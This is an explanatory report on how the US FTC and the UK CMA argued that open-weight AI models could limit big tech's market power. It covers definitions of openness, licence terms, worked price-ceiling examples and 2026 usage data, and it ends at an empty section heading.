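# Competition regulators on open-weight AI models: the US FTC and the UK CMA

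## The two agencies, their documents and what they mean by open

In 2023 and 2024, two competition regulators, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), argued that AI models anyone can download and run could help stop a few large technology companies from dominating AI. They reasoned that such models give other businesses something to build on that those companies do not control. Both agencies attached conditions to this view, which they published in staff blog posts, reports and a speech. None of these has the force of law.

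A competition regulator is a public body that enforces the laws protecting rivalry between firms. Its main concern is market power, a firm's ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. Market power is not illegal in itself, but regulators step in when a merger would create it or when a firm uses unfair means to gain or keep it.

The FTC has up to five commissioners, including a chair, a post Lina Khan held from 2021 to January 2025. The agency can sue to stop a merger. *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024) gives the example of its suit against Nvidia's purchase of Arm, which would have given a leading chip company control over designs that its competitors rely on. The FTC can also act against "unfair methods of competition", and it enforces consumer protection law. *Comments of Andy Jung* (2024), by a lawyer at the think tank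 TechFreedom, describes how consumer protection law applies to AI. The FTC's deception authority covers uses of AI that are likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably. Its unfairness authority covers substantial injuries that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC can also study an industry without accusing anyone, as it did when it opened an inquiry into partnerships between AI companies and cloud providers. In November 2023 it made it easier for its staff to issue compulsory demands for information in AI investigations, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis.

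The CMA has a similar range of tools, but it can block a merger by its own decision, whereas the FTC generally needs a court order. It can punish cartels and the abuse of a dominant position, and it enforces consumer law. It can also run a market study, which looks at a whole sector whether or not any firm has broken the law, and a fuller market investigation, which can end in orders that firms change how they do business. Since January 2025 it has also had digital markets powers, which let it designate a very large technology firm as having "strategic market status" in a particular activity and then set rules of conduct for that firm alone. These powers were still in a bill before Parliament when the CMA wrote its reports on AI, so the agency was partly studying markets that it expected to regulate later.

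### Models, weights and the value chain

The CMA studied foundation models, which are large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, mostly weights, until the model's outputs fit the data. Because these numbers hold what the model has learned, anyone who has them can run the model on suitable machines. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, without repeating the first and most expensive stage. The CMA's initial report, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), lists a version of Meta's LLaMA model for which that stage took 21 days on 2,048 specialised chips.

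Many developers keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's software sends a request to the developer's servers, which run the model and return the answer. The developer usually charges by the token, a piece of text about the size of a word or part of one. The customer depends on the developer's prices and terms. Some developers also let customers run a closed model on the customers' own systems under contract, so the weights of a closed model do not always stay on the developer's servers.

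The CMA described all this as a value chain that begins with compute (chips and data-centre capacity), data and expertise. Developers use these to build models, which they release by download, through an API or on a cloud company's platform. The developers or other firms then build the models into products such as search engines and office software. Microsoft, Amazon and Google appear at several points along the chain because they own data centres, develop models and sell products that use them. Publishing a model's weights changes only how the model is released, so whoever downloads it still needs chips to run it and customers to sell to.

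### The documents in order

The CMA moved first, opening a review on 4 May 2023 with a short launch document, *AI Foundation Models* (2023). Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, and its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, wrote the foreword. The review had three themes: competition in developing models, the effect of models on other markets, and consumer protection. The CMA left other subjects to the government and other regulators, including jobs, copyright, privacy, artificial general intelligence and most questions of AI alignment. Its later support for open models is therefore a judgement about competition and consumers rather than an assessment of all the possible consequences of releasing a model.

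The FTC's first contribution was *Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns*, a blog post published on 29 June 2023 by staff in its Bureau of Competition and Office of Technology. Reuters reported on it the same day in *US antitrust enforcer says generative AI 'raises competition concerns'* (2023). The staff wanted to identify the building blocks of generative AI and explain how competition could go wrong. They were mainly worried that one company, or a handful, might control an essential input and use it to distort the markets that depend on it. They also warned of "open first, closed later" tactics, in which a firm draws in users with an open product and later restricts access. The CMA quoted that warning less than three months later.

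The quotation appears in the CMA's initial report of 18 September 2023, which is 128 pages long and has the same main title as the launch document. The agency had consulted more than 70 developers, businesses, academics and other interested parties. It set out better and worse ways the market might develop, without forecasting what would happen, and proposed principles to steer towards the better ones. One principle was "sustained diversity of business models", which, according to the legal publisher Conventus Law, covers both open and closed models.

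By the following spring the CMA was more worried about large firms. It published a short update paper, *AI Foundation Models*, on 11 April 2024, and a much longer companion, *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024), on 16 April. These confirmed the final principles and added three risks: firms that control critical inputs might withhold them from rivals, powerful firms might use their hold on existing markets to distort customers' choice of AI services, and partnerships between major players might strengthen already strong positions. The technical report still described open-source models as "an important force for competition and innovation".

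On 10 July 2024 staff in the FTC's Office of Technology published "On Open-Weights Foundation Models", the agency's only post devoted to the subject. It is no longer on the FTC's website, but Jung quoted parts of it at a public FTC meeting three weeks later. In the passages he quoted, the staff associated open-weight models with innovation, competition, wider choice and lower costs, but also recognized that lower barriers could help people who wanted to use AI for "spam, scams, and other harmful uses". Jung approved of the staff's position and preferred the FTC's existing powers to new laws such as California's proposed SB 1047.

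Khan gave the fullest surviving statement of the FTC's view in a speech on 25 July 2024 at Y Combinator, a San Francisco investor in start-ups. She told an audience of company founders that open-weight models could free them from the "arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers". She also warned that the owner of an open model may close it later, that the licence may stop others from competing, and that criminals can use open models too. Five days later the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, also supported openness and called for active monitoring of the risks in a press release titled *NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation* (2024).

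None of these documents is legally binding. The FTC's commissioners must vote to bring a lawsuit or issue a rule, but they don't vote on staff posts, and a chair's speech commits only the chair. Even a rule the commissioners approve may not survive in court. Khan told the founders that the FTC had banned clauses that stop employees from joining competitors, but a federal judge in Texas set the ban aside the next month. Ignoring the CMA's principles is not in itself illegal either, but companies can use them to judge what kinds of deal and conduct are likely to attract an investigation.

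The CMA said in its initial report that it had not defined a "market" in the legal sense. Defining one is normally an early step in showing that a firm is dominant. The CMA had also found no systematic usage or revenue figures that would show who led the market. Its report is an informed reading of a young industry and does not establish that any firm held too much power or that open models had reduced that power.

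### What counts as open

In ordinary software, "open source" has a fairly settled meaning. The source code is public, and people can inspect, change and share it under the terms of the licence. AI models do not fit this meaning well, because most of what makes a model useful is in its weights, which come from the training data. A developer can publish the weights and keep the data secret, or publish the code that runs the model and keep the weights secret.

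Khan said the FTC used the term "open-weights models", meaning models whose weights are publicly available, because the software definition of open "does not translate neatly to AI". This is a yes-or-no test that doesn't depend on whether the developer has published the code or the data, or on what the licence allows. Khan treated restrictive licences as a separate problem. The term has since spread well beyond the FTC. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July industry letter on Microsoft's website, uses it without arguing for it. It is still easy to misread. Bloomberg Government wrote in *FTC's Khan Backs Open AI Models in Bid to Avoid Monopolies* (2024) that open-weight models disclose what a model "picked up and was tweaked on" in training, which sounds as if they reveal the training data, though publishing weights does not do so directly.

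The CMA kept the older term, "open-source", and was less consistent. Under the main definition in its initial report, an open-source release can consist of the code, the model's architecture and the training data, and "in some cases" the weights as well. But in a table comparing models' performance, the CMA sorted them into open and closed mainly by whether the public could get the weights. Later in the report, it described the availability of weights as openness "in a narrow sense". It also used "closed" inconsistently. In one table, the word means a model kept inside the company, and a model available through an API is "limited". In the performance table, GPT-4 is closed, although OpenAI sold it through an API. The CMA knew the terminology was poor, and cited researchers who thought "open" was often closer to marketing than to technical description.

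In its technical report of 2024 the CMA placed models on a spectrum. At one end are proprietary models and those for internal use. At the other are non-commercial models that come with both their weights and their "training recipes". The best-known version of this idea is the gradient of release that Irene Solaiman, a policy researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, published in 2023. It has six steps:

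- fully closed, with no access for outsiders;
- staged release, in which the developer widens access over time;
- hosted access, in which people use the model through the developer's own website or app;
- access through an API;
- downloadable;
- fully open, with the weights, code and data all available.

Llama 2 shows how much the choice of definition matters. Meta released the model in July 2023 with its weights but without its training data. The licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users and restricted using the model's outputs to improve other language models. Llama 2 is an open-weight model under the FTC's test, regardless of the missing data and the licence terms. It is downloadable on Solaiman's gradient, one step short of fully open. The CMA's 2023 table lists it as open. Under the CMA's 2024 wording, it should fall short of the open end of the spectrum because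 Meta did not publish everything needed to retrain it, yet the CMA called it "open-source" in the same report.

Stricter definitions would exclude it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, adopted one for AI in October 2024. That definition requires the code, detailed information about the training data, and a licence that lets anyone use the system for any purpose. Few prominent models come close to meeting it. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none supplied the required information about data.

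The FTC's narrow term, "open-weight", is probably the more useful one for an argument about competition. A start-up that wants to avoid depending on a supplier's API needs the weights and permission to use them commercially. It can usually manage without the training data, which matters more to researchers who want to study or rebuild the model. But "open-weight" does not imply that commercial use is permitted. Meta licensed the original LLaMA for research only, so a business could not lawfully have built a product on it, yet the CMA's technical report counts it among Meta's open-source models.

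The loose use of "open" also affects the CMA's statistics. In August 2023 it counted 160 foundation models, of which 68 were open, 60 closed and 31 limited. For the period from September 2023 to March 2024 it reported 52 new open-source models and 21 closed or limited ones. These figures show that developers were releasing many models for download, but not how many of those models a business could freely use or how many were good enough to attract users.

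### What became of the documents

The FTC's post on open weights disappeared from the agency's website in September 2025, a little over a year after it was published. Wired reported the removal that October, and Gizmodo repeated the report in *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*. Khan had left before the removal, and Andrew Ferguson was chair under President Trump. The removal looks odd because two months earlier the White House had published an AI Action Plan that encouraged companies to release open models and used the phrase "open weights".

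The FTC probably removed the post because of who had published it. It gave no reason, but it had taken down two other Khan-era posts on AI in August, both about harm to consumers, and more than 300 posts in March. The Action Plan also called for a review of the AI investigations that the FTC had begun under Khan, as Common Dreams noted in *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*. The deletion is weak evidence that the US government had turned against open models. There is better evidence that the FTC's view of its own role has changed. In 2026 the law firm Proskauer described the agency as still bringing cases, but with "a more restrained conception" of its authority.

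There was no such break in Britain. After April 2024 the CMA turned from general principles to particular companies. It examined Microsoft's partnerships with Mistral and OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, and decided in each case that the arrangement was not a merger it could review. It then began to use its digital markets powers, and designated Google in search in October 2025. According to Stan (2026), in *UK regulator toughens Google choice screen proposals as AI assistants rise*, the CMA proposed in September 2026 that Google add AI assistants to the screens on which Android and Chrome users in the UK choose a search service, with a yearly prompt to pick a default. The proposal concerns how AI products reach consumers, not the release of weights, and it does not change what the CMA wrote about open models in 2024.

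## How open weights are supposed to limit market power

The FTC and the CMA made much the same argument for open-weight models, although neither agency set it out in steps. It has four premises:

1. Training a foundation model costs so much that few firms can do it.
2. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other firms can build on the model without paying for that training.
3. A customer who can run a model itself, or choose among several companies that host it, is less exposed to one supplier's price rises and withdrawals.
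4. Developers of closed models therefore have to keep their prices down and their quality up, or lose customers.

Without the fourth premise, the argument would not show that open weights limit market power. Even if the other three were true, closed developers could still charge what they liked if too few customers thought the open models good enough.

### What Khan and the CMA argued

Khan told founders that building a foundation model is "resource- and capital-intensive" because it takes engineers, computing infrastructure and data. She warned that a firm that controls these inputs can shut smaller companies out. The CMA took a similar view in its April 2024 update paper, noting that only a handful of firms could rely on their own computing resources. But it also reported that developers were releasing small models that they said could match much larger ones on some tests. The premise that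 foundation models take heavy resources to build is therefore safest for the most capable ones.

Khan said that open-weight models let developers "focus their capital on products and services, rather than expensive model training". Investors could then fund new uses of AI instead of paying each start-up to train its own model. The CMA's technical report covered a wider group, listing university researchers among those who could build on open models without the inputs to make one from scratch.

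The third premise is that open weights make customers less dependent on their suppliers. Khan said that open models make it less likely that a start-up will "have the ground shift under them" when a supplier suddenly charges much more for API access. The CMA added the risk that a developer retires a model that a customer's product relies on. A customer who has downloaded the weights can keep using them. Even a customer who hasn't downloaded them gains some protection, because several companies can host the same open-weight model and compete to sell access to it.

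Khan only implied the fourth premise when she said that open-weight models could promote competition and lower costs. The CMA came closer to stating it when it wrote that easy switching is vital if firms are to face "robust competitive constraints" and not raise prices unduly, but it was discussing switching between models in general.

Two of the CMA's principles, Diversity and Choice, apply here. Under Diversity, the market should sustain a range of model types, release methods and business models. Under Choice, businesses and consumers should be able to decide how they use models and to switch between them. The CMA thought that each principle needed the other, because customers need both different models to choose from and the ability to switch.

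The FTC and the CMA wanted different things from open models. Khan, speaking for start-ups, valued open weights because they could free small companies from dependence on large suppliers. The CMA wanted a lasting mix of open and closed models, and said that firms that develop the best models should be able to profit from their investment. If open models replaced closed ones entirely, start-up founders might be content, but the market would not meet the CMA's Diversity principle.

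### The CMA's evidence in 2024

The CMA's technical report relied on a count by researchers at Stanford University, who knew of more than 330 foundation models worldwide by March 2024. Over 120 of those had come out since September 2023. The CMA classified 52 of these newer models as open-source and 21 as closed or limited, leaving around 50 unclassified.

It also gave examples of companies building on each other's work. Abacus.AI, an American company, made Smaug-72B by fine-tuning Qwen-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and said the result beat both the original and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Microsoft made a small mathematics model, Orca-Math, from one of Mistral's models. These examples are good evidence for the second premise, since neither company had to train the underlying model itself.

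The evidence for the third premise was weaker. The CMA had heard that businesses may build prototypes on closed models, which are ready to use, and later move to open ones to save money and avoid depending on one developer. It illustrated this with a diagram of a hypothetical business from the investment firm Menlo Ventures. When the CMA asked businesses and others about their own experience, most said they had not switched providers. One thought the costs of switching were no worse than for other hardware or software.

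The competitive pressure on a closed developer depends on how many customers would leave if it raised its price. That in turn depends on how the alternatives compare in price and quality, and on how much money and effort switching takes. The number of open models released is an especially poor measure of this pressure. Fifty new open models put no pressure on a closed developer if its customers would not consider using any of them, whereas a single good one might put a lot of pressure on it, even with few users, if many customers could credibly threaten to switch.

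### An invented example

Suppose a firm uses 2 billion tokens a month from a closed model at $5 per million, so its monthly bill is $10,000. Another company hosts an open-weight model at $1 per million, which would cut the bill to $2,000. Switching would take $30,000 of engineering work, or $2,500 a month spread over a year. The open model is also somewhat worse, and the firm values the lost quality at $6,000 a month. Switching would cost the firm a total of $10,500 a month, which is $500 more than it pays now, so it keeps using the closed model.

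The closed supplier can raise its price until the bill reaches $10,500. At 2,000 million tokens a month, that is $5.25 per million:

price ceiling = open model's price + (monthly switching cost + monthly value of lost quality) ÷ millions of tokens a month

$5.25 = $1 + ($2,500 + $6,000) ÷ 2,000

If the two models were equally good, the $6,000 would disappear and the ceiling would be $2.25. Each extra $2,000 a month that the firm would pay for better quality raises the ceiling by $1. The open model limits what the closed supplier can charge, but the limit loosens as the quality gap grows.

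A rival closed model may set the ceiling instead of the open one. If a second closed developer sold an equally good model at $3, and switching to it cost the same, the ceiling would be $4.25 with or without the open model. The ceiling also depends on the customer's size. A firm with ten times the usage and ten times the quality loss, but the same $30,000 of engineering work, would leave at about $4.13. Large customers are therefore likely to benefit first, and a supplier can offer them private discounts without lowering its price for everyone else.

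Quality here means anything that matters to the customer, including legal protection. The CMA heard that this was an important factor in choosing a model. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had promised to cover customers against copyright claims, which not every developer can afford to do. But the CMA suggested that a business worried about copyright might prefer an open model with well-documented training data.

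### How far behind the open models are

In 2026 the gap in quality between open and closed models was small on most general measures. Mozilla reported that on 1 September the top four models in an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis were closed and the next four were open. The best open model was three points behind the leader, at 60% of the price. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts open models' average lag at about four months. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Both kinds of model could complete tasks that take a person less than eight hours, but only closed models could complete those that take between eight and twelve.

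The gap is wider on some kinds of work. NeuronFeed's *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens* reports that experts who graded answers to professional tasks put Anthropic's closed Fable 5 ahead of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by 92 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, they would prefer Fable 5's answer about 63% of the time.

The effect of a four-month lag depends on the customer. A firm that needs the same routine job done each month, such as sorting customer emails, only has to wait until an open model does it well enough. The quality term in its price ceiling then falls towards zero. But if a firm always needs the best model available, open models will remain behind what it needs.

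A worse model can still be worth using if it is cheap enough. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a closed model completes 90% of a firm's coding tasks at $1 an attempt, and an open-weight model completes 70% at 10 cents an attempt. Over 100 tasks, the open model saves $90 but fails 20 more times, so it is cheaper overall only if each failure costs the firm less than $4.50 to fix, which covers very little of a programmer's time.

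A firm could also use both models, trying the open one first and sending only the 30 failures to the closed one. This would cost $40 per 100 tasks instead of $100. It works if the firm can tell cheaply that a task has failed, as it often can with code that comes with tests. The closed developer would keep the customer but lose 70% of the revenue from it.

### Whether customers can leave

Few businesses can run the largest open models themselves. Kimi K3 needs at least 64 specialised chips, according to NeuronFeed. Patience (2026) wrote in *Patience on AI* that Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October, runs on two desktop computers, but a machine that can run a model for one person may be far too slow for a company with thousands of users. Most firms will probably get open models from a host instead, as Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* predicted.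 One host, Fireworks, says it handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day. A firm that uses a host still depends on a supplier, but it can switch suppliers without changing models.

There is now much better evidence of switching than the CMA had. Vercel, an American software company, runs a gateway that passes requests from its customers' applications to many different models. It reported that these customers replace models so quickly that a model has a half-life of six weeks (Cawley, 2026, *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*). Some of them are probably just upgrading to the same developer's next model. The rise of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, is stronger evidence of switching between developers. DeepSeek went from under 1% of the gateway's tokens in April 2026 to second place behind Anthropic in July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes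 Google on volume, cost per token falls*. In one month, Google lost more than half its share of the tokens used for personal assistants, and DeepSeek's share more than tripled.

These customers did what the third premise predicts, but they are not typical, because they had already chosen a service that makes switching easy. The engineering cost in the invented example would be close to zero for them. A company that uses AI through its office software has no such gateway and may not know which model it is using.

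### Four ways to measure the market

Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of the tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 11% in April to 29% in June. It reached 36% in July and 56% in August, and by October heise online (2026) was reporting a figure above 70%. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that their share of spending was much lower, at under 4% in June and 14% in August.

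The figures differ on other services. On the gateway run by the data company Databricks, the open-weight share rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*). Databricks' published comparison of open and closed models covers only the models it hosts. On OpenRouter, a service similar to Vercel's, an earlier five-month study described by MIT Sloan found that closed models had close to 80% of tokens and nearly 96% of revenue. By mid-2026, open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens that could be matched to a named model (Tunguz, 2026, *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*).

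These services' data cover only part of the market. a16z's *State of AI* put OpenRouter's traffic at over 1 trillion tokens a day, when OpenAI's API alone was handling about 8.6 trillion. Vercel's gateway handles tens of trillions of tokens a month, a volume Fireworks says it can process in a day or two. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who tracks open models, called all the available measures "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026).

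Stefan Thomas, a law professor at the University of Tübingen, examines turnover, tokens, downloads and web traffic as possible measures of market share in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). Thomas argues that firms use models in so many ways that it is hard to find comparable data covering the whole market.

The four measures disagree because they count different things. Turnover makes cheap models look unimportant and misses firms that run free weights on their own machines. Token counts treat routine and difficult requests alike, and favour models that use more tokens to do the same job. Downloads leave out almost every closed model, and one download may serve a million users or none. Web traffic counts visits to chatbots' websites, so it misses models that work inside other software. On one gateway in August 2026, open-weight models had a majority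 of the market measured in tokens but a seventh of it measured in dollars.

Competition authorities usually define a market, calculate each firm's share of it and then judge whether any firm has too much power. Thomas concludes that where shares can't be measured properly, these steps merge into one inquiry into how competition works. That inquiry would need more evidence, especially from surveys. Authorities would ask customers at what price they would leave and where they would go, as in the invented example.

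### Whether closed developers charge less

Supporters of the fourth premise say that market shares are the wrong measure. Patience argues that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, makes a similar argument from the theory of contestable markets, which holds that even a firm with no rivals will keep its prices down if a competitor could easily enter. Alderson compares open-weight models to generic drugs, which hold down the prices of branded ones. The comparison slightly overstates the case for open models, because a generic drug has the same active ingredient as the branded one and patients give up very little by switching, whereas customers who choose an open model usually give up some quality.

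Vercel's figures allow a rough test of whether open weights put pressure on prices. The average price of a token on its gateway fell by 23.2% in August, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026). Combining this with the shares of tokens and spending for July and August suggests that the average open-weight token became almost a quarter cheaper, while the average closed token became about 5% more expensive. The overall average fell because customers moved to open models and those models became cheaper, not because closed models did.

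This doesn't show that closed developers raised their prices, because customers may have moved their simplest work to open models and kept paying for the most expensive closed ones. In August, customers were still paying nearly eight times as much for the average closed token as for the average open one, about the same ratio as in the OpenRouter study. Many customers evidently think the difference in quality is worth a great deal for some work.

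Prices have fallen a great deal over a longer period. NeuronFeed estimated that the cost of running models fell fiftyfold in three years. Open-weight models probably contributed, but so did better chips, more efficient models and competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which would have continued without open-weight models. The fourth premise would have stronger support if a closed developer cut its price or offered discounts soon after a rival released a good open model.

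## When open weights fail to limit market power

Even if open-weight models are holding prices down now, they may not continue to. Their developers may stop publishing new ones, or attach terms that prevent some customers from using them. The supply may depend on a few rich companies. Whoever trains the models, most people may still rely on the same large firms for the chips, data centres and software needed to use them.

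### Open first, closed later

In June 2023 FTC staff warned of tactics that "lock-in customers and lock-out competition". The law firm Vinson & Elkins quoted this warning in *Generating Scrutiny* and objected that the staff had mostly not explained how the practices that worried them would break antitrust law.

A year later Khan described how the tactic works. A firm uses openness to attract developers and grow quickly. Its product becomes more valuable as more people use it, and the firm collects data that help improve it. Once users find it hard to leave, the firm closes the product. Khan's example was Facebook, which let outside developers connect their apps to it and later, according to an FTC lawsuit, cut back access for apps that challenged it.

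Facebook could cut off apps because they needed a live connection to its servers. A model's weights are files, and a developer can't switch off a copy on a customer's machine. Developers of open models also learn less from their users. They generally don't see the feedback and usage records that closed developers collect, according to *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of the July 2024 report on open models by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency.

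The Facebook case also suggests that the tactic is hard to punish. In January 2022 a federal judge refused to let the FTC pursue its complaint about app developers, because Facebook had dropped the policy in 2018. Meta won the rest of the case in November 2025.

A developer can still withhold its next model. The CMA noted in its technical report that a firm might publish its early models and keep later ones closed. Customers could go on using and fine-tuning the old model, but they usually couldn't rebuild it. The European Open Source AI Index's page *Mistral Large 3*, for example, lists no information about that model's training data. This may not matter for a routine task that the old model already does well, but the model would fall further behind the state of the art every month, which matters to a firm that wants to stay near it. If every developer stopped publishing weights and closed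 models kept improving at the same pace, open models' lag behind closed ones would grow from about four months today to about sixteen months in a year.

The CMA gave the French company Mistral as its example of a developer that changed course. Mistral published the weights of its first models in 2023, then in 2024 released its new Large, Medium and Small models under paid commercial licences. At the time, this looked like the start of the pattern Khan described.

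Mistral then reversed course. In December 2025 it released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with few restrictions (The Decoder, *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model*). It used the same licence for Small 4 in March 2026 (Mistral, 2026). Large 4 followed in October, at first only through Mistral's API. Mistral promised to publish the weights three weeks later and did so (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

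Mistral probably returned to open weights because it had never become dominant. Closing a product is profitable only if customers have no better alternative, and by 2025 Mistral's customers could choose among several good Chinese open models. Mistral now markets openness as a way for companies and governments to own and control their AI.

Before Large 4 was released, Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the model's weights would come under Mistral's own licence rather than a standard one. On 31 October Mistral deprecated Large 3, meaning that it advises customers to use Large 4 for new work. Customers who rely on Mistral's API will probably lose access to Large 3 eventually, but those who downloaded it can keep it.

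Meta still publishes the weights of some of its models. It released Llama 2 in 2023 and Muse Spark Open in October 2026, but neither release commits it to publishing its next model or its best one. A company can keep releasing weaker models while selling access to better ones. This is harder to spot than a sudden end to open releases, and may weaken the limit that open models place on prices just as much.

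### Licences that restrict competitors

Khan's second warning was that a developer could publish a model's weights under terms that stop others from using it "to meaningfully compete". Stability AI, a developer of image and language models, had a licence in 2024 that shows how this might happen. The CMA described its three tiers:

- Non-Commercial, for research and personal use;
- Professional, for customers that earn under $1 million a year, have raised under $1 million from institutional investors and have fewer than a million users a month;
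- Enterprise, for larger companies.

Suppose a start-up with no revenue builds an app on one of these models and then raises $2 million from investors. It no longer qualifies for the Professional tier, so it must either reach an agreement with Stability AI or rebuild the app on another model. Having the weights on its own machines doesn't help, because it no longer has the right to use them commercially. The start-up is in much the same position as an API customer whose supplier raises the price.

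Two restrictions in Llama 2's licence affected different companies. One was a limit of 700 million monthly users, which almost no start-up comes near, so it did not stop the founders in Khan's audience from building products. It applied to a handful of very large companies, which were among those best able to use the model to compete with Meta. The other restriction was on using Llama 2's outputs to improve other language models. It could affect much smaller firms, but only if they were developing models themselves.

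A developer can also charge the companies that host its model. NTIA cited a 2023 news report that Meta would charge the largest cloud companies for Llama 2. Hosts may pass part of such a fee on to customers. In the invented example of the firm choosing between a closed and an open model, a royalty of 20 cents per million tokens, passed on in full, would raise the most the closed supplier could charge from $5.25 to $5.45.

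Apache 2.0 avoids these problems because it lets anyone use, change and sell the model without paying, and the developer can't withdraw that permission from people who keep to the terms. Customers worried about licences can favour models released under it, although the developer may choose a different licence for the next version, as Mistral did.

After Khan left the FTC, another US antitrust official made a similar point about licences. In September 2025 Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that a "truly open model" could promote competition "if done correctly". She was referring to models with few or no restrictions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025).

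### Who pays for the training

In its 2024 technical report, the CMA observed that some of the best-funded firms had developed many of the most capable open models, citing Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the work of Mistral, which had raised a lot of money. FTC staff had expressed a similar concern in 2023. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, the staff thought newcomers without enough computing power might have to rely on established companies' open models.

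A large firm that supplies open models can decide how much competition they create, which is a problem for the regulators' argument. Google, for example, sells access to its closed Gemini models, so it has little reason to publish a version of its open model, Gemma, that is good enough to replace them.

By late 2026 the leading suppliers were different. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*, presented Mistral as the challenger to Chinese developers. When Mistral released Large 4's weights, it published these results from two sets of tests run by Artificial Analysis, one of coding and one of finding and fixing security flaws:

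| Open-weight model | Developer | Coding (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | Security (Cyber Index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 41% | 51% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 40% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 31% | 57% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | 21% | 41% |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | 6% | not given |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection AI, US | 3% | 34% |

Mistral chose which results to publish, and the ranking varies by test. On a different coding test, Beam scored 44% and Large 4 scored 62%, a much smaller gap. Still, Meta is the only one of the six developers among the large American technology companies that worried the CMA.

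This mostly supports the competition argument. DeepSeek and Moonshot have no closed American model to protect, so they have less reason to hold back their open models. More firms also seem able to train a leading open model than the CMA feared. Mistral trained Large 4 in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips, according to Franzen. That is far more chips than a university has, but Meta expected to have 350,000 of an earlier type by the end of 2024.

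The benefit is smaller for customers who can't or won't use Chinese models, perhaps because of government rules or security concerns. Apart from Large 4, the best open model available to them scored 6% on the coding test in the table. With Large 4, they lose nothing by avoiding Chinese models, but they depend heavily on one French company, Mistral. Mistral is courting these customers by advertising that it trained Large 4 in Europe and that they can run it on their own systems.

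Developers' reasons for publishing weights can also change. NTIA suggested that a company might publish weights to get its technology adopted first, to push competitors out, or to benefit from improvements that outsiders make for free. Chip and cloud companies gain from open models because users need computers to run them. Microsoft and Nvidia, which both hosted the July 2026 industry letter in favour of open weights, have this interest.

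The best protection against a developer deciding to stop releasing open weights is to have many developers with different backers and different reasons for publishing. If Meta stopped, customers could still get open models from Mistral, Reflection AI and several Chinese companies. These developers are not fully independent of one another, however, because the Chinese government could restrict all the Chinese ones at once.

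### Chips, clouds and the products people already use

NTIA warned that open weights might create "the perception of more competition" while a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff. It thought open weights were unlikely to have much effect on the development of the most advanced models, but might make the market for products built on models more competitive.

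NTIA now seems to have been too pessimistic about model development, since open models have stayed close behind closed ones. Its concern about computing power has held up better, because publishing a model's weights doesn't add chips or data centres, and a popular open model increases demand for both.

The CMA's three key risks concern this kind of control. The first is that firms may withhold critical inputs. A cloud company might restrict access to computing power to hold back a competing model, or to protect a product that the model threatens, such as a search engine. Open weights reduce this risk because a business that can't get enough chips to train a model can often still adapt an open one.

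The second risk is that powerful firms may use products people already have to steer them towards particular AI services. The CMA gave the example of Microsoft, which had built its Copilot assistant into Office, Windows and Bing. An office worker who clicks the Copilot button isn't comparing models, and so may never try a cheaper and equally good open-weight model, even though its weights are public.

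The CMA's third concern is that partnerships may strengthen firms that are already powerful. It found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. It accepted that such deals could help independent developers succeed, but worried that large firms might also use them to suppress potential competitors.

Cloud companies can profit from open models as well as closed ones. The CMA noted in its update paper that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offered open models on their platforms by 2024. If a customer replaces an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud with Kimi K3 on the same cloud, OpenAI loses a sale but Microsoft still gets paid for the computing. Microsoft gave a similar reason for offering Llama 2 in 2023, saying that a choice of models would strengthen its cloud business. Nothing obliges cloud companies to host open models on good terms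 either, as the American Civil Liberties Union and others told NTIA.

Open weights do make it easier to leave a particular cloud company. In 2024 Microsoft had the only outside cloud that offered OpenAI's models, so a customer who wanted to change clouds might have had to change models too. A customer can take an open-weight model to another cloud. A compressed version of Large 4 runs on four Nvidia chips, according to Stanciuc, so some mid-sized companies could run it themselves, though they would still be buying from Nvidia.

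### What the agencies did about partnerships

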